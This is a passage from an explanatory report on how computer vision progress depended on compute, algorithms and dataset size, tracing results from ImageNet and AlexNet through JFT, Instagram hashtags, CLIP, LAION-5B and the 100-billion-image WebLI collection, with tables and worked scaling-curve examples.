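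Later networks used more computing. Epoch AI estimates that training ResNet-152, the deepest version of the 2015 winner, took 1.0 × 10^19 operations, 21 times as many as AlexNet. On AlexNet's two chips, the same training would have taken around four months. But better design mattered too. GoogLeNet won in 2014 with layers that shrink the data before the calculations that need the most computing. It beat VGG, a network with an error of 7.3%, using about an eighth of VGG's training compute. ResNet added shortcuts that let a signal skip layers, which made it practical to train a network with 152 layers. More people were also working on the problem. The contest attracted 21 teams in its first three years combined and 36 in 2014 alone.

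This doesn't show that data was unimportant, because the rules fixed the training set and the contest couldn't measure what more images would have done. The contest also began with a dataset far larger than most of its predecessors. Convolutional networks had existed since the 1980s, but a network of AlexNet's size would have overfitted badly on Caltech-101's 9,000 pictures. Krizhevsky and colleagues thought that earlier datasets were too small for recognising objects in realistic photographs, and they expected better results simply from waiting for faster graphics chips and bigger datasets. Over the next few years, faster chips did bring better results, but the effect of bigger datasets was barely tested.

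Russakovsky and colleagues could compare the two influences more directly in a separate contest, in which programs had to find and outline every object from 200 categories. The contest's training set grew between 2013 and 2014. The score was average precision, where 100 is perfect.

| Comparison on the same test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam team's 2013 method, with the 2014 data | 22.6 | 26.3 | 3.7 |
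| RCNN, another method, with the 2014 data | 31.4 | 34.5 | 3.1 |
| Amsterdam team's 2014 method, with image-classification data added | 32.0 | 35.4 | 3.4 |
| Amsterdam team's 2014 method instead of its 2013 one, same data | 26.3 | 32.0 | 5.7 |

The winning score rose by 21.3 points that year, from 22.6 to 43.9, so most of the gain came from better methods. Still, teams that changed nothing else gained three or four points from each increase in data, and Russakovsky and colleagues expected more data to help further. These results are better evidence about the effect of data than those of the classification contest, though they cover only one year and a few teams.

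### Human error on ImageNet

The commonly quoted human error rate on ImageNet, 5.1%, comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had an annotator practise on several hundred pictures and then label 1,500 test pictures, with 13 example photographs shown for each category. A second annotator, who had practised less, got 12.0% wrong.

The annotator's 5.1% error was measured on 1,500 pictures, which gives a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way, even as an estimate for that one person. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by researchers at Microsoft, reported an error of 4.94% and claimed the first published result better than a human's. The difference of 0.16 points is much smaller than the margin of error. ResNet's 3.57% later that year was clearly lower than the annotator's score, but hardly anyone has practised this task, so it is unknown whether the best people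 could do as well.

Untrained people do much worse. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports error rates of 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%, for five people who had no time limit. They were staff and friends, not a representative sample. By that standard, AlexNet had already reached human level in 2012. The date of "human-level" image recognition therefore shifts by about three years depending on whether the comparison is with a trained or an untrained person, and forecasters need to specify which they mean.

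According to *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, the two main kinds of mistake people made on the test were confusing similar categories, such as some of the 120 breeds of dog, and not realising that a category existed. Programs have an advantage with the second kind, because they don't forget any of the 1,000 names. The Microsoft researchers warned that their result didn't mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general, and their network got 49% of the letter openers wrong.

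### How fast training compute grew

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) measures the growth in training compute across 123 milestone systems. It counts the arithmetic operations in training where a system's paper gives enough detail, and otherwise multiplies the training time by the speed of the chips and an assumed rate of use. The estimates cover only the final training run, not failed attempts or experiments.

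The compute used to train machine learning models doubled about every 20 months before deep learning and about every 6 months afterwards, according to Epoch AI's summary of the paper *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022). The faster growth began between 2010 and 2012. Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010, because several networks before AlexNet already had its main features. More tentatively, they identified a separate group of very large models from companies, starting around 2015 or 2016. These used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as other models of the same year, but their compute grew more slowly, doubling about every 10 months.

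A 2018 analysis by Amodei and Hernandez had found a doubling time of 3.4 months, but it used only about 15 record-setting systems, which is a poor basis for a trend. Over five years, that rate implies 200,000-fold growth, compared with about 1,000-fold for a doubling time of 6 months.

This kind of mistake is easy to make even with the larger dataset. The summary also says that training compute grew by a factor of 10 billion between 2010 and 2022, but doubling every 6 months for 12 years gives a factor of only about 17 million. Comparing a small model from 2010 with the largest ones of 2022 gives roughly 10 billion.

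Epoch AI has since updated the estimate with 428 notable models. Its headline figure is growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010, but the results table on the same page lists 4.7, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2. The difference hardly matters, since the two figures correspond to doubling times of 5.6 and 5.4 months. Individual models vary widely around the trend. Growth among the ImageNet winners was slower, as the 21-fold increase from AlexNet to ResNet-152 is equivalent to doubling every 9 months.

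### Cheaper chips and higher spending

Epoch AI says that most of the growth in training compute since 2010 came from higher spending rather than cheaper computing. HumanProgress' prices allow a rough check. They fell 46% a year, so a dollar bought about 1.85 times as much computing as the year before. For training compute to grow 4.4 times a year, spending must have grown about 2.4 times a year. Over five years, computing per dollar would have grown about 22 times and spending about 76 times. If prices fell by only 37% a year, which is probably nearer the truth, spending grew about 2.8 times a year.

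More than half of the growth in training compute came from people's willingness to spend more, and a forecaster who extended the trend as if it were all technical progress would have missed this. Spending can't more than double every year for nearly as long as chips have kept improving, because it would exceed any company's budget. It still had a lot of room to grow in 2012, when training AlexNet took only two consumer chips and less than a week.

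### Splitting the progress between algorithms, compute and data

Better algorithms, more compute and more data often arrive together, so working out how much each contributed takes a statistical model. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted one to more than a hundred vision models tested on ImageNet. They measured top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the first guess is correct. In their model,

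accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. C is a score for compute and D is a score for data:

- C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(training compute relative to AlexNet's)
- D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images relative to AlexNet's 1.28 million)

The formula uses the year as a proxy for better algorithms. The year appears in both scores because a new method might make better use of the same compute or the same images. The formula multiplies the two scores, so a low score on either holds accuracy down. The table shows the formula's predictions when one input changes at a time.

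| Starting from AlexNet | Predicted top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| No change | 60.7% |
| Ten times the images | 61.9% |
| Ten times the compute | 66.4% |
| One more year of better algorithms | 63.6% |
| Four more years of better algorithms | 71.1% |

AlexNet actually scored about 63%, so the formula is slightly low at the starting point. Compute limited accuracy far more than data did in 2012. With unlimited images and nothing else, accuracy would have risen only to 71%, while unlimited compute would have raised it to 86%. (Nobody should take those two limits literally, since they are far outside the range of the data.)

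To estimate how much each factor contributed to the improvement from one model to another, Erdil and Besiroglu changed the year, the compute and the number of images one at a time and recorded the gain at each step. Each factor's gain depends on the order of the changes, so they averaged the gains over all six orders, a method called Shapley values. ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 below are relatives of the 2015 winner. BiT-L and ViT-e are later Google models trained on much larger image collections.

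| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | No increase |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

*Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) attributes about 45% of the gains to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. But the split depends heavily on the period. In the first row, data contributes nothing because both networks trained on the same images. Once researchers began to use larger datasets, data accounted for about a quarter of the gains.

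Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months (8.95, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4). Over four years, the central estimate implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 41, but the interval allows for anything from about 4 to 12,000.

An earlier study, by Hernandez and Brown in 2020, found a halving time of 16 months, which is inside the interval. They retrained 15 well-known models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. This method is more direct, but its result depends on the accuracy target. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated a halving time of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and 0.67 months for 88%. An old method may never reach a difficult target however much compute it gets, so nearly all the improvement is attributed to newer algorithms.

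The most important finding for dataset forecasts is that better algorithms mainly helped researchers use compute more efficiently, and did much less to reduce the number of images they needed. It is also one of the weakest findings. More than half of the models were trained on exactly the same images, so there was little variation for estimating the effect of data. The estimated yearly improvement in data efficiency was 38%, with an interval from −47% to 134%, which includes no improvement. Extra images also usually came from other collections used for pre-training. Judging by AlexNet's extra images, these may help much less than more pictures of the contest's own categories, and an attempt to adjust for this didn't improve the fit.

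Erdil and Besiroglu also consider ImageNet a poor test of computer vision. They chose it because nobody had run the older models on the better tests that came later. Perhaps 1% to 2% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, but their formula assumes that perfect accuracy is possible. They warn against using the formula to predict the performance of models with unusual combinations of data, compute and algorithms. Epoch AI, which published the study, still gives nine months as the main result and lists no revision.

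## 2017 to 2024: billions of web images and what each increase bought

By 2017, graphics chips and neural networks had been growing for five years, but most vision researchers still trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. The main obstacle to larger datasets was labelling. ImageNet's workers made nearly 50 judgements for each picture the team kept, so collecting 300 million pictures the same way would have required about 15 billion judgements, or almost 240 years for one person making two a second.

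Google, Facebook and OpenAI avoided this by using weak labels, which cost almost nothing because people had already written them for other reasons. Datasets with purpose-made labels hardly grew. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (Emam, Kondrich and colleagues, 2021) found that new public labelled datasets had stayed roughly the same size since 2012.

| Year | Dataset | Images | Where the labels came from | Public? |
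|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | JFT-300M (Google) | 300 million | Web pages and search users | No |
| 2018 | Instagram (Facebook) | 3.5 billion | Hashtags | No |
| 2021 | CLIP's training set (OpenAI) | 400 million | Text found with the pictures | No |
| 2021 | JFT-3B (Google) | nearly 3 billion | A partly automatic process | No |
| 2022 | LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | Text found with the pictures | Yes, until 2023 |

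The largest set in the table grew nearly twelvefold between July 2017 and May 2018, then by only two-thirds over the next four years. The next big jump, to 100 billion, came in 2025. Villalobos and colleagues' figure of 3 billion for the largest training set in 2022 seems to leave out the Instagram images.

### Google's 300 million images

Google built JFT-300M from the data behind its image search. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that started with over a billion image-label pairs and used signals from web pages, links between pages and user feedback to decide which pairs to keep. That left 375 million labels in 18,291 categories. About 20% of these labels are wrong, partly because the program confused things like tortoises and tortoiseshell glasses.

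Sun and colleagues pre-trained a 101-layer ResNet on these labels, then adapted it to other tasks using hand-labelled pictures. On ImageNet, top-1 accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.2%. On COCO, a test of finding objects in everyday scenes, the score rose from 34.3 to 36.7 out of 100. The gains were modest for about 250 times as many images.

"Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era" (2017) also tested pre-training on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tripling added a similar amount. Larger networks benefited more. On COCO, pre-training on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet raised the score by 1.87 points for a 50-layer ResNet and 3 points for a 152-layer one. The number of categories made little difference. With 30 million images, the score was 31.9 using all 18,291 categories and 31.2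 using only the 941 that matched ImageNet's.

But each run went through its images four times, so a run with ten times as many different images also processed ten times as many images in total and used ten times as much computing. The COCO results below show why this matters.

| Pre-training images | Times through | Images seen | COCO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.2 million | 150 | 180 million | 34.5 |
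| JFT, 30 million | 4 | 120 million | 31.9 |
| JFT, 300 million | 1.3 | 390 million | 35.0 |
| JFT, 300 million | 4 | 1.2 billion | 36.8 |

Training on ImageNet gave better results than training on 25 times as many JFT images when the total number of images processed, counting repeats, was fairly similar. The training settings also differed, so label quality may not explain the whole gap. Some of the apparent gain from more data must come from longer training, because tripling the number of passes through the same 300 million images added 1.8 points.

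Computing power was the new limit. Sun and colleagues planned about ten passes through the data but stopped after four, which took two months on 50 graphics chips. They had no time to look for better training settings, so they thought their results understated the value of the data.

### Instagram's hashtags

Facebook's researchers trained models to predict the hashtags on 3.5 billion public Instagram pictures. Hashtags make fairly good labels because people add them to help others find a picture. But as *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) explains, some hashtags, such as #repost, have nothing to do with what the picture shows, and people leave out many that would apply.

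*Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues, 2018) used up to 17,000 hashtags that matched nouns in WordNet, with synonyms such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos merged. Nobody checked the pictures. Training one network on the full set took 22 days on 336 graphics chips. That was more than 600 times the chip-days AlexNet had needed, and the chips were faster than AlexNet's.

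Pre-training on 940 million Instagram pictures raised a network's ImageNet accuracy from 79.6% to 84.2%. A larger network pre-trained on the same pictures reached 85.4%, a record at the time. Without those pictures, making the network larger had hardly helped, which supports Sun and colleagues' finding that network size and data need to grow together.

To measure the effect of dataset size, Mahajan and colleagues pre-trained networks on between 3.5 million and 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, then froze each network and trained only a simple final layer on ImageNet's labels. Accuracy again rose by a similar amount each time they multiplied the data by the same factor, until the gains slowed between 1 billion and 3.5 billion pictures. Part of the slowdown on the standard ImageNet test is unavoidable because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but gains also slowed on versions with 5,000 and 9,000 categories,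 where accuracy was well short of any ceiling.

The choice of hashtags mattered at least as much as the number of pictures. On the standard test, the best result was 83.3% with 940 million pictures and 1,500 hashtags that matched ImageNet's categories, and 83.6% with 3.5 billion pictures and 17,000 hashtags. On the test with 9,000 categories, though, the larger set of hashtags did about 7 points better. A forecaster who looked only at the standard test would have concluded that the extra variety made almost no difference.

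Mahajan and colleagues also replaced some of the hashtags with random ones to test how much wrong labels reduce accuracy. Replacing 10% of them lowered accuracy by less than one point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two. This is good evidence that a model can learn well from a very large dataset despite careless labelling, although random mistakes are probably less harmful than consistent ones. If every picture of tortoiseshell glasses is labelled "tortoise", more pictures won't correct the error.

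The gains were smaller in other kinds of task. Pre-training on Instagram helped networks name objects more than it helped them draw accurate boxes around them, and it made a network worse at locating points on people's bodies (65.3% against 67.0% with ImageNet). In their survey, Emam and colleagues conclude that pre-training clearly helps when its task resembles the final one. They cite work in which ImageNet pre-training gave no lasting benefit on COCO unless the researchers used less than a tenth of COCO's own training pictures. They also argue that human labels remain indispensable, but most of the team worked for Scale AI, which sells labelling.

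### How CLIP learns from captions

Models trained on JFT and Instagram images could only choose from a fixed list of labels. OpenAI's CLIP learned from whole captions instead, so it could sort pictures into categories nobody had chosen before training (Radford, Kim et al., 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*).

A public collection of 100 million Flickr photographs had too few usable captions. Many titles were only filenames, and the collection shrank to 15 million once the team dropped photographs without a proper English title or description. The team instead collected 400 million pairs of image and text from the internet, using 500,000 search terms such as common words and the titles of popular Wikipedia articles. It kept at most 20,000 pairs per term so that common subjects wouldn't swamp rare ones.

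Training works like this:

1. The program takes a batch of 32,768 pairs.
2. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and another turns each caption into a list of the same length. The program scales every list so that, as an arrow in space, it has length 1.
3. The program compares every picture with every caption by multiplying their lists number by number and adding up the products. The total is 1 if the two arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A batch gives 32,768 × 32,768 comparisons, or about 1.07 billion.
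4. For each picture, the program turns the scores into probabilities that each caption is the right one. If t is an adjustable multiplier, the probability for a caption with score s is e^(ts) divided by the sum of e^(ts) over all the captions. It also does this in the other direction, from each caption to all the pictures.
5. The error for each picture or caption is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to its true partner. The training procedure adjusts both networks, and t, to reduce the average error. This pulls true pairs together and pushes the others apart.

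Suppose a batch had only three pairs, and a picture scored 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 with the other two. With t at its starting value of about 14, the captions' probabilities would be 77%, 18% and 4%, and the error would be 0.26. Large batches make the task harder because they are more likely to contain several captions that nearly fit.

Radford and colleagues first tried training a network to write each caption word by word. It learned ImageNet's categories slowly, because the same picture could have many different captions. Training it to predict which words a caption contained, in any order, was three times as efficient, and training it to match whole captions to pictures was four times as efficient as that.

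CLIP was trained on 32 passes through its data, or 12.8 billion images counting repeats. To use it for zero-shot classification, a person writes a caption for each category, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the one most similar to the picture. The wording matters because a name alone, such as "crane", could mean a bird or a machine. Using "A photo of a..." captions instead of names alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging 80 different wordings added another 3.5.

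The best version of CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without training on any of its labelled photographs, about the same as the original ResNet-50. An earlier zero-shot system reached 11.5%. Radford and colleagues also compared CLIP with a simple classifier trained on ResNet-50 features and each test's own labels, and CLIP scored higher on 16 of 27 tests. They admit that they checked their progress on thousands of labelled test pictures while developing CLIP, so it wasn't developed entirely without labels.

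CLIP was poor at counting objects, classifying satellite pictures and telling aircraft apart. It also misread 12% of MNIST's handwritten digits, while the type of recogniser that Bell Labs had abandoned misread only 7.6% after training on MNIST. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's 400 million training pictures and found almost none that looked like MNIST's. Models trained on huge datasets do well partly because the data includes something similar to nearly everything in the test, and they can fail badly when it doesn't.

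Exact repetition of test pictures in the training set doesn't seem to explain much of this success. Sun and colleagues found near-copies of 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures in JFT-300M, and removing them hardly changed the results. For CLIP, the median overlap across 35 tests was 2.2%, and it rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points, though the duplicate detector may have missed some copies.

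Radford and colleagues estimated that zero-shot CLIP would need about 1,000 times more training compute to match the best specialised systems across their tests, which was infeasible at the time. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, 4.4 times a year, compute would increase that much in a little under five years. But such an estimate assumes no improvement in methods or data, and later systems improved both.

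### Where the curves flatten

The best measurements of the gains from more images come from Google's JFT-3B, which has about 30,000 categories. Google's researchers had by then switched from convolutional networks to vision transformers, which cut a picture into small squares and process them much as a language model processes words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) reports that vision transformers pre-trained on JFT-300M needed a quarter to half as much compute as ResNets to reach the same accuracy.

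In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues trained models with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on 1 million to 3 billion images. They then froze each model and trained a simple classifier on ten labelled pictures from each ImageNet category. The table gives the accuracy of L/16, a fairly large model with 303 million parameters.

| Images seen | 30 million different images | 300 million | 1 billion | 3 billion |
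|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | 66.0% | 66.5% | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| 0.49 billion | 69.3% | 71.4% | 71.3% | 71.5% |
| 1.6 billion | 72.2% | 77.0% | 76.9% | 76.8% |
| 8.2 billion | 68.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 80.5% |
| 16.4 billion | 67.2% | 78.7% | 81.0% | 81.5% |

Sun and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of having more distinct images from the effect of training on more images in total, counting repeats, but this table shows them separately. In the shorter runs, a larger dataset hardly helped, because the model didn't train long enough to use the extra images. In the longest run, the model trained on each image in the smallest dataset more than 500 times and overfitted, so its accuracy fell.

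If we take the best result in each column, going from 30 million to 300 million images gained 7.3 points, while going from 300 million to 3 billion gained only 2.0. The gain per tenfold increase was shrinking, whereas earlier logarithmic trends had suggested it would stay constant. Datasets take about 11 years to grow tenfold at the usual rate, but switching to a model six times larger, with the same 3 billion images, gained 3.4 points straight away, though the larger model also trained for slightly longer.

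The smallest models gained almost nothing from extra data. One with 5.5 million parameters got 51.6% with 30 million images and 52.1% with 3 billion. A later paper on satellite images, *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025), cites Zhai and colleagues' study as evidence that data remains the limiting factor even with billions of images. That claim seems too strong for L/16, which gained only half a point from the last 2 billion images.

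Zhai and colleagues also fitted a curve to the best error achieved with each amount of compute:

error = a × (C + d)^(−b) + c

Here C is training compute, b is the exponent and c is the error floor. The extra term d keeps the predicted error finite when C is zero. The curve is therefore flat at both ends and falls steadily in between, over a bit more than two orders of magnitude of compute. A forecaster with results only from the middle would see a straight line on a logarithmic chart and could not tell where it would bend. Zhai and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for larger scales or other kinds of model.

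### A worked example

*Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) fitted scaling curves to vision transformers trained on JFT-3B and found an exponent for data of about 0.65, give or take 0.06. Zhai and colleagues' results for L/16 on the same dataset make it possible to try this exponent out. The usual formula becomes

error = a × n^(−0.65) + e

where n is the number of images seen, in units of 0.49 billion. Two short runs, in which no picture repeated, are enough to find a and e:

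- At 0.49 billion images, n = 1 and the error was 28.5%, so a + e = 28.5.
- At 1.64 billion images, n = 3.33 and the error was 23.2%. Since 3.33^(−0.65) is 0.457, this gives 0.457a + e = 23.2.
- Subtracting one from the other gives 0.543a = 5.3, so a = 9.8 and e = 18.7.

For the longest run, with 16.4 billion images seen, n = 33.3 and n^(−0.65) = 0.102. The predicted error is 0.102 × 9.8 + 18.7, or 19.7%.

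The actual error was 18.5%, slightly below the formula's floor of 18.7%, which no amount of data was supposed to beat. The long run also had to reuse its images more than five times, which should have made its error higher than predicted. A curve with an exponent of 0.45 passes through the same two starting points, has a floor of 15.8% and predicts 18.4%, very close to the actual error. But as with Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' curves, the early results aren't enough to determine which exponent to choose.

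An error of 1.2 points is reasonable for a prediction ten times beyond the data. The estimated floor is much less reliable, because it differs by almost 3 points between two curves that agree on everything measured so far. Forecasts of when progress will stop depend on the floor, so they deserve less trust than forecasts of the next tenfold increase.

### LAION-5B and the open copies of CLIP

Other researchers couldn't check most of these results, because JFT, the Instagram collection and CLIP's training set were private. LAION, a non-profit group, built a public alternative. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes 5.85 billion pairs of image and text, of which 2.32 billion have English text. LAION used CLIP to compare each image with its text and discarded poor matches, a check that paid workers had done for ImageNet. This made the work cheap enough for a group without a large company's resources, but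 it probably also removed good pairs that CLIP wrongly scored as poor matches.

Cherti and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained open versions of CLIP on up to 2 billion of LAION's pairs. With this public data, they confirmed that error fell along a power law in several kinds of test, including zero-shot classification and text-based image search. But the open models and OpenAI's followed different curves, despite identical designs and similar training methods. Cherti and colleagues attributed the difference to the mix of training images.

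That is a serious problem for predicting accuracy from dataset size, because a scaling curve measured on one collection doesn't necessarily apply to another, even for the same model. In another example, Zhai and colleagues found that JFT-3B produced better models than JFT-300M even when training had used fewer than 300 million images. Training had not yet repeated a picture from either set, so the larger number of images can't have been the reason. JFT-3B must have had more useful pictures or better labels.

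LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after researchers found that it included images of child sexual abuse, and later released a cleaned version. As with Tiny Images three years earlier, nobody had looked at most of the pictures. One person looking at two pictures a second would need about 93 years to see them all. Automatic filters can search for known illegal images, but they can't guarantee that a collection of this size contains nothing harmful.

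### Throwing images away

If some images are much more useful for training than others, a smaller, well-chosen set could produce a better model than a larger one. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher et al., 2022) argues that choosing images well could also change the shape of the scaling curve. Under an ordinary power law, most new examples add little because they resemble ones the model has already learned from. If researchers could rank examples by usefulness and discard the redundant ones, the model would keep learning something new from each addition. In theory, error could then fall exponentially with the number of images kept.

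On the invented curve used earlier, halving the error above the floor three times takes 1,000 times as many images. If improvement were exponential instead, each halving would take the same number of extra images, so if the first took a million, three would take 3 million.

Sorscher and colleagues tested this with ResNets on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of photographed house numbers, and error did fall faster than a power law. They also compared ten ways of ranking ImageNet's pictures, then developed a new one that takes little compute, needs no labels and did about as well as the best of the methods that need them.

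These results come from small, clean datasets and depend on a very good ranking of the examples. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that discard examples by score generally fail when they keep about 30% of the data or less. Their performance drops sharply, so they can't beat the power law where the savings would be largest. One likely reason is that a small selection of the most unusual pictures no longer resembles the pictures the model will be used on. It seems that discarding images can save some training, but that exponential improvement remains mostly theoretical.

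*DataComp* (2023) introduced a competition that fixed the training method and let teams change the data, the reverse of the ImageNet contest. In one track, teams chose from the same large pool of web images, and in the other, they could bring their own. Smaller, carefully filtered selections could produce better models than larger ones from the same pool.

This is some of the clearest evidence that a raw count misleads, because the method stayed the same. But a filter that does well in the competition may suit the competition's tests, much as Mahajan and colleagues' 1,500 hashtags suited ImageNet. Teams also still need a large pool of images to filter, so training sets can shrink while the collections behind them keep growing.

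### Rare subjects

Torralba and colleagues expected even the largest collections to have few examples of many things, and this was true of JFT-300M. It has over 2 million pictures of flowers but only 131 of train conductors, and about 2,000 of its categories have fewer than 20 pictures each.

Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, compared CLIP-style models' accuracy on a concept with how often it appeared in their training data. They counted the pairs in which each concept appeared in both the picture and its text, using four training sets of 3 million to 400 million pairs. They measured accuracy on 17 classification tests and two tests of searching for pictures or captions. Each tenfold increase in examples of a concept added a roughly constant amount of accuracy. They found the same pattern in models that generate pictures.

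This suggests that "zero-shot" is a misleading name, because the models did best on things that appeared often in their training data. The pattern also fits CLIP's trouble with handwritten digits. But the comparison can't prove that rarity alone causes the errors. An obscure aircraft type is rare on the web and also hard to tell from other aircraft, so it might remain difficult even with plenty of examples.

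Simply making datasets larger is a slow fix for the problem. If JFT-300M grew by 0.09 orders of magnitude a year with the same mix of subjects, it would take about 46 years to have as many pictures of train conductors as it now has of flowers. Balancing the subjects helps much sooner. Mahajan and colleagues gained 5 to 6 points on ImageNet by showing the network rare hashtags more often, without adding any pictures. For a subject with only 131 examples, searching for more pictures would be better still.

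## 2025 and 2026: one hundred billion images, smaller selected sets and video

In 2025 Google DeepMind trained models on 100 billion image-text pairs, ten times as many as in Google's earlier WebLI collection, to measure how much the extra data would help on common tests and on rarer subjects (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*). Over the next year and a half, other groups got similar or better results on some tests with far fewer images, and several turned to video.

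### One hundred billion images

The new collection, WebLI-100B, is private, as JFT was. The team removed harmful images, personal information and copies of images used in more than 90 common tests, but didn't filter for quality or language. The text for each image came from the title of its web page and its alt-text, the description a page supplies for people who can't see the image.

To measure the effect of dataset size, Wang and colleagues drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs from the full collection. They trained every model on 100 billion images, counting repeats, about eight times as many as CLIP. That took 100 passes through the 1-billion-pair sample, ten through the 10-billion-pair sample and one through the full collection. Models of the same size therefore used the same compute, and only the number of different images varied.

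The models were vision transformers of three sizes, the largest with about 600 million parameters. They learned to match pictures with text much as CLIP does, except that they classified each combination of picture and text separately as a match or a mismatch. The table gives error rates for the largest model.

| Test | 1 billion images | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
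| Average of 15 common tests | 27.3% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| Dollar Street, naming where a photo was taken | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Average of six tests of cultural diversity | 46.7% | 41.8% | 39.5% |
| Matching captions, widely used languages | 53.4% | 43.1% | 41.8% |
| Matching captions, seven rarer languages | 86.6% | 73.7% | 70.9% |

Going from 10 to 100 billion images made no difference to the average score on the common tests, which include ImageNet, identifying pet breeds and car models, and searching for captions. A statistical test of whether the gains outweighed the losses gave a p-value of 0.9, so there was no sign of a consistent improvement. For the six tests of cultural diversity, which use photographs of household objects and landmarks from around the world, the p-value was 0.002.

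Dollar Street is a set of photographs from homes in different countries and at different incomes. The researchers tested geolocation by giving each trained model ten labelled examples per place and having it predict where other photographs came from. The medium-sized model got 41.7% right with 100 billion different images and 35.9% with 10 billion repeated ten times. It got 36.4% with 1 billion, slightly more than with 10 billion, so differences of half a point mean little here. But all three model sizes gained between 3.7 and 5.8 points when the number of different images rose from 10 billion to 100 billion.

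Wang and colleagues use the 5.8-point gain as their main example, but no other cultural test improved as much. The average gain over the six tests was 2.3 points for the largest model and 2.7 for the medium-sized one. This is a real improvement, but it required 90 billion extra images.

### Why the common tests flattened

A random sample that is ten times larger has about ten times as many pictures of each subject. Suppose the 10-billion set has 10 million pictures of a popular subject and 1,000 of a rare one. Suppose also that every subject follows the same scaling curve, in which the error is 80 points above the floor at 100 pictures and each tenfold increase in pictures halves that gap.

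| Subject | Excess error with 10 billion images | With 100 billion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 40 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Popular | 2.5 points | 1.25 points | 1.25 points |

Most of ImageNet's categories are animals and objects that people often photograph and post online, so they behave like the popular subject. Udandarao and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in examples of a concept added a roughly constant amount of accuracy, but that pattern can't continue once a concept is common enough.

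The language results allow a rough check, because Wang and colleagues give each language's share of the collection. Telugu makes up 0.036%, or about 360,000 pairs in the smallest sample, 3.6 million in the middle one and 36 million in the full collection. When the largest model had to find the right picture for a Telugu caption, its error was 98.2% with the smallest sample, 84.4% with the middle one and 79.6% with the full collection. English makes up 35% of the collection, and the error for English captions fell by only 0.6 points in the last step. Maori makes up 0.001%, or about a million pairs out of 100 billion, and the error for Maori captions stayed above 99%.

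Gains shrank even for the rarer languages. Error fell by an average of 12.9 points between 1 and 10 billion images and by 2.8 points between 10 and 100 billion. Larger models gained more from the increase to 100 billion (1.1, 2.1 and 2.8 points for the three sizes), so a model with more than 600 million parameters might benefit more from the full collection. Wang and colleagues doubt that model size limited their results, arguing that a model that was too small would not have improved on rare subjects at all.

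Another possible explanation is that scores have more room to improve on tests with high error rates. Wang and colleagues checked this across languages and found only a weak relationship between a model's accuracy and its gain.

They also fitted scaling curves to each model's results during training to estimate a floor, the error that would remain if the model kept training on the same collection forever. For the largest model on ImageNet, the fitted floor was 26.7% with 1 billion different images, 24.5% with 10 billion and 23.3% with 100 billion. Repeating a billion images would therefore never have reached the 25.6% that the model achieved with 10 billion. The difference between the last two floors suggests that the full collection might gain another half a point over the 10-billion-image sample with much longer training, though fitted floors are unreliable.

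### What the extra images didn't improve

One of the most useful roles for a vision model is processing images for a system that answers questions about them. Wang and colleagues tested this by connecting their medium-sized models to a language model and training the combination, called PaliGemma, on a range of tasks. With the vision model frozen, the average score was 73.6 for the model pre-trained on 1 billion images, 72.7 for 10 billion and 73.9 for 100 billion. Using a hundred times as many different images raised the average score by 0.3 points, less than the unexplained 0.9-point drop between 1 billion and 10 billion.

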